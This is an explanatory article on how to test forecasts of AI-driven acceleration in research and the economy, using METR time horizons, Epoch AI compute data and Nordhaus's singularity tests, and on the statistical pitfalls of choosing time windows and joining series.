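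The fourfold figure is probably too high, because employees estimated their own gains and because it covers only tasks done by people, which are just part of research. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers reported 1.4-fold to twofold gains. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2 to 4 percent per point.

Other uncertainties could push the result the other way. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which 9 percent exceeds. The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year. If half of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, had come with the last four points, each of those points would have raised productivity by 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, so their estimate is better evidence about the past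 year or two than about the next year.

They also cite direct signs that AI has become more useful in research. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers 50 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures show that AI is doing more of the work, but lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and a better decision may save only a little time.

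Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it starts. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total compute needed falls from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Further gains in the same part could save at most another 0.01 units. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that stops this way a growth spurt.

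A harder problem for historical estimates is that training compute grew throughout the period. There is good evidence that many algorithmic improvements work better in larger models. If some only work in larger models, the measured growth in efficiency depended partly on the growth in compute. A software-only loop with fixed compute could then fade even if the historical data put it above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found these improvements because they were planning larger models, and would have found others if compute had been fixed. Past data cannot settle this, because developers never held compute fixed.

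### How the fitting window changes the trend

METR's time horizon illustrates another difficulty with short series. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives different doubling times depending on where the data start. The last column extends each trend for two years from a horizon of five hours.

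| Start of the data | Doubling time (days) | Growth per year | Horizon after two years (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 | 3.6-fold | 65 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold | 240 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17-fold | 1,470 |

In full-time work, these horizons come to less than two weeks, about six weeks and almost nine months. Every row uses the same organisation's measurements and an exponential curve, and only the starting date differs.

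Superexponential growth would produce faster growth in the later windows, but so would a single increase in the growth rate around 2024. Such an increase could come from a new training method, for example, without any feedback from AI to research. Recent models also appear in all three windows, so a few unusually good ones could affect every row, especially the one for the shortest window.

METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. If the whole reduction came at the end of a two-year window, it would lengthen an 89-day doubling time to about 93 days, a change much smaller than the difference between the rows. In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months, or about 128 days. That figure is for the length of task that models complete 80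 percent of the time.

The same month, METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The most recent part of the series is therefore the least useful for detecting acceleration. If a model's true horizon is 30 hours but the tests can only establish that it is at least 16, a fitted curve may appear to slow down even though progress has not slowed.

### Nordhaus's singularity tests

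In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus, who compiled the long series on computing costs, looked for signs of acceleration in the whole economy. He defines a singularity as a point after which advances in information technology and AI make economic growth rise sharply and keep rising. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, his six tests suggest no singularity before 2100.

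One test is whether productivity growth is speeding up. If computers were about to transform the economy, the output from a given amount of labour and capital should grow faster each year. Productivity growth had been slowing instead, so the economy failed this test.

Another test looks at capital's share of income, the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. Near a singularity it should approach 100 percent, because machines could do nearly everything. A higher share also means a stronger feedback loop from investment. When the share is 35 percent, the default in Epoch AI's GATE model, doubling the capital stock raises output by about 27 percent. When it is close to 100 percent, doubling capital almost doubles output, which can then pay for another doubling. The default comes from estimates of between 20 and 60 percent, so the economy is far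 from a singularity on this measure too.

More recent evidence on productivity supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under 0.5 percent a year. That would be a welcome improvement for most rich countries, but it is far smaller than the gains a singularity would involve.

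These results are good evidence that the whole economy was not already accelerating, but much weaker evidence about AI research, which could accelerate for some time without affecting national statistics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is plausible, because AI may improve fastest at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while most of the economy depends on other skills. A failed productivity test is therefore stronger evidence against a gradual, economy-wide approach to a singularity than against a sudden one that begins inside AI laboratories.

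The tests are easy to repeat because Nordhaus's *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) is a public archive. A researcher can check the original results, then add newer figures and see whether any change in the results comes from recent events or from revisions to the old data.

### A fair test, step by step

Most of the problems above arise when researchers choose the data, the time window or the measure of success after seeing the result. In a fair test, they fix as much as possible beforehand.

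1. State the prediction as a quantity, a date and a range, and say what result would count against it. Christiano's doubling test does this for world output. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median answers were a 20 percent chance from experts and 8 percent from people with a strong forecasting record.
2. Fix the data vintage by saving a copy of the dataset, together with the rules for which observations to include.
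3. Fit the model to an early period only. Choose the cut-off date before looking at how the later data behave.
4. Use the fitted model to predict the later period, with a range that allows for random shocks and measurement error.
5. Make the same prediction with a plain exponential, and compare how much probability each model gave to what happened. If the takeoff model gave the result a 40 percent chance and the exponential gave it 20 percent, the result doubles the odds in favour of the takeoff model.
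6. Repeat the test with other plausible values for the uncertain data, and with other starting dates. If the winner changes, report that as the result.

Training compute provides a rough example. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models grew 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020. Extending that rate from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, gives 7 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2025. Grok 4, the largest known training run at that date, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the exponential forecast was about 14 times too high. A curve that accelerated from the same starting rate would have missed by even more, while one that slowed down would have been more accurate than either.

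Measurement error is unlikely to reverse this. Even if Grok 4 used three times as much compute as estimated, the exponential would still have been more than four times too high. A much larger, undisclosed training run could change the result, and so could a different sample. For notable models as a whole, Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.2-fold a year with data up to June 2020 and 4.1-fold with data up to May 2024, so an accelerating curve might do better there. The example also breaks the second rule, because Epoch AI calculated the early growth rate in 2024, using models that a forecaster in 2020 might not have had in the data.

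Davidson's prediction is harder to test this way. No statistical office records the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, and his 10th and 90th percentiles are so far apart that most outcomes would be compatible with them. Researchers can test parts of the model, such as its predictions for spending, hardware and software, but they should test each part separately because errors in opposite directions could cancel out and make the overall forecast look accurate.

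### Which series can test which claim

| Series | Claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| World population and output before 1500 | Growth was much slower in the distant past | Whether it accelerated smoothly or in jumps |
| World output since 1500 | Growth rises with the size of the economy; output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Whether AI will restart the acceleration |
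| Productivity and capital's share of income | The whole economy is approaching a singularity | Whether AI research is accelerating by itself |
| Computing speed per dollar, with research spending | Returns to hardware research are above 1 | How much AI could speed up chip design and production |
| Training compute | Developers can cross a given FLOP gap in a given time | How wide the gap is |
| Algorithmic efficiency, with research effort | Returns to software research are above 1 | Whether progress would continue with fixed compute |
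| Time horizons and capability scores | AI capabilities are improving faster than before | Whether AI caused the speed-up, and what it is worth to the economy |

The second column lists claims that each series could support or contradict if the data were good enough. The data on algorithmic efficiency, in particular, are not yet good enough.

### Why the series cannot simply be joined

A curve fitted to both the 12,000 years of output data and the 15 years or so of rapid growth in training compute would have little meaning, even though the output series is long enough to show changes in growth and the compute series covers the technology in question.

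World output is the value of everything the world produces, while training compute is one input to one kind of product. During the 2010s, world output grew by about 3.5 percent a year, and the training compute of notable models grew about 3.2-fold a year. Joining the two series around 2010 would make the growth rate jump more than thirtyfold without any change in the size of the economy. That jump would affect a regression's estimate of B, although it would come entirely from switching to a different quantity.

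The series also grew for different reasons. Training compute grew quickly partly because companies moved money and chips into AI from other uses. The world economy as a whole cannot draw resources from elsewhere, so its long-run growth had to come from more people, more capital and better technology.

Even a common unit would not solve the problem, because the feedback loop has changed. The old loop depended on higher output leading to more people. Davidson argued in 2021 that once that link broke, capital and technology alone were not enough to keep growth accelerating. An AI loop would rely on a workforce that developers can copy, so an exponent estimated from the old loop may not apply to it.

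There is also no neutral way to weight the observations. Epoch AI's fit for notable models uses 428 observations and Roodman's preferred output series has 35, so training compute determines the result if each observation counts equally. Weighting each year equally instead makes the last 15 years about 0.1 percent of the record, so they hardly affect the result.

A better approach is to use each series for a different part of the model. Long records of output can show whether growth accelerated when more output led to more people and more ideas. Researchers can use data on hardware and software to estimate the return to research, a ratio that does not depend on whether progress is measured in dollars or FLOP. They can then put those estimates into a model of the AI feedback loop and test the model's predictions as new data arrive.
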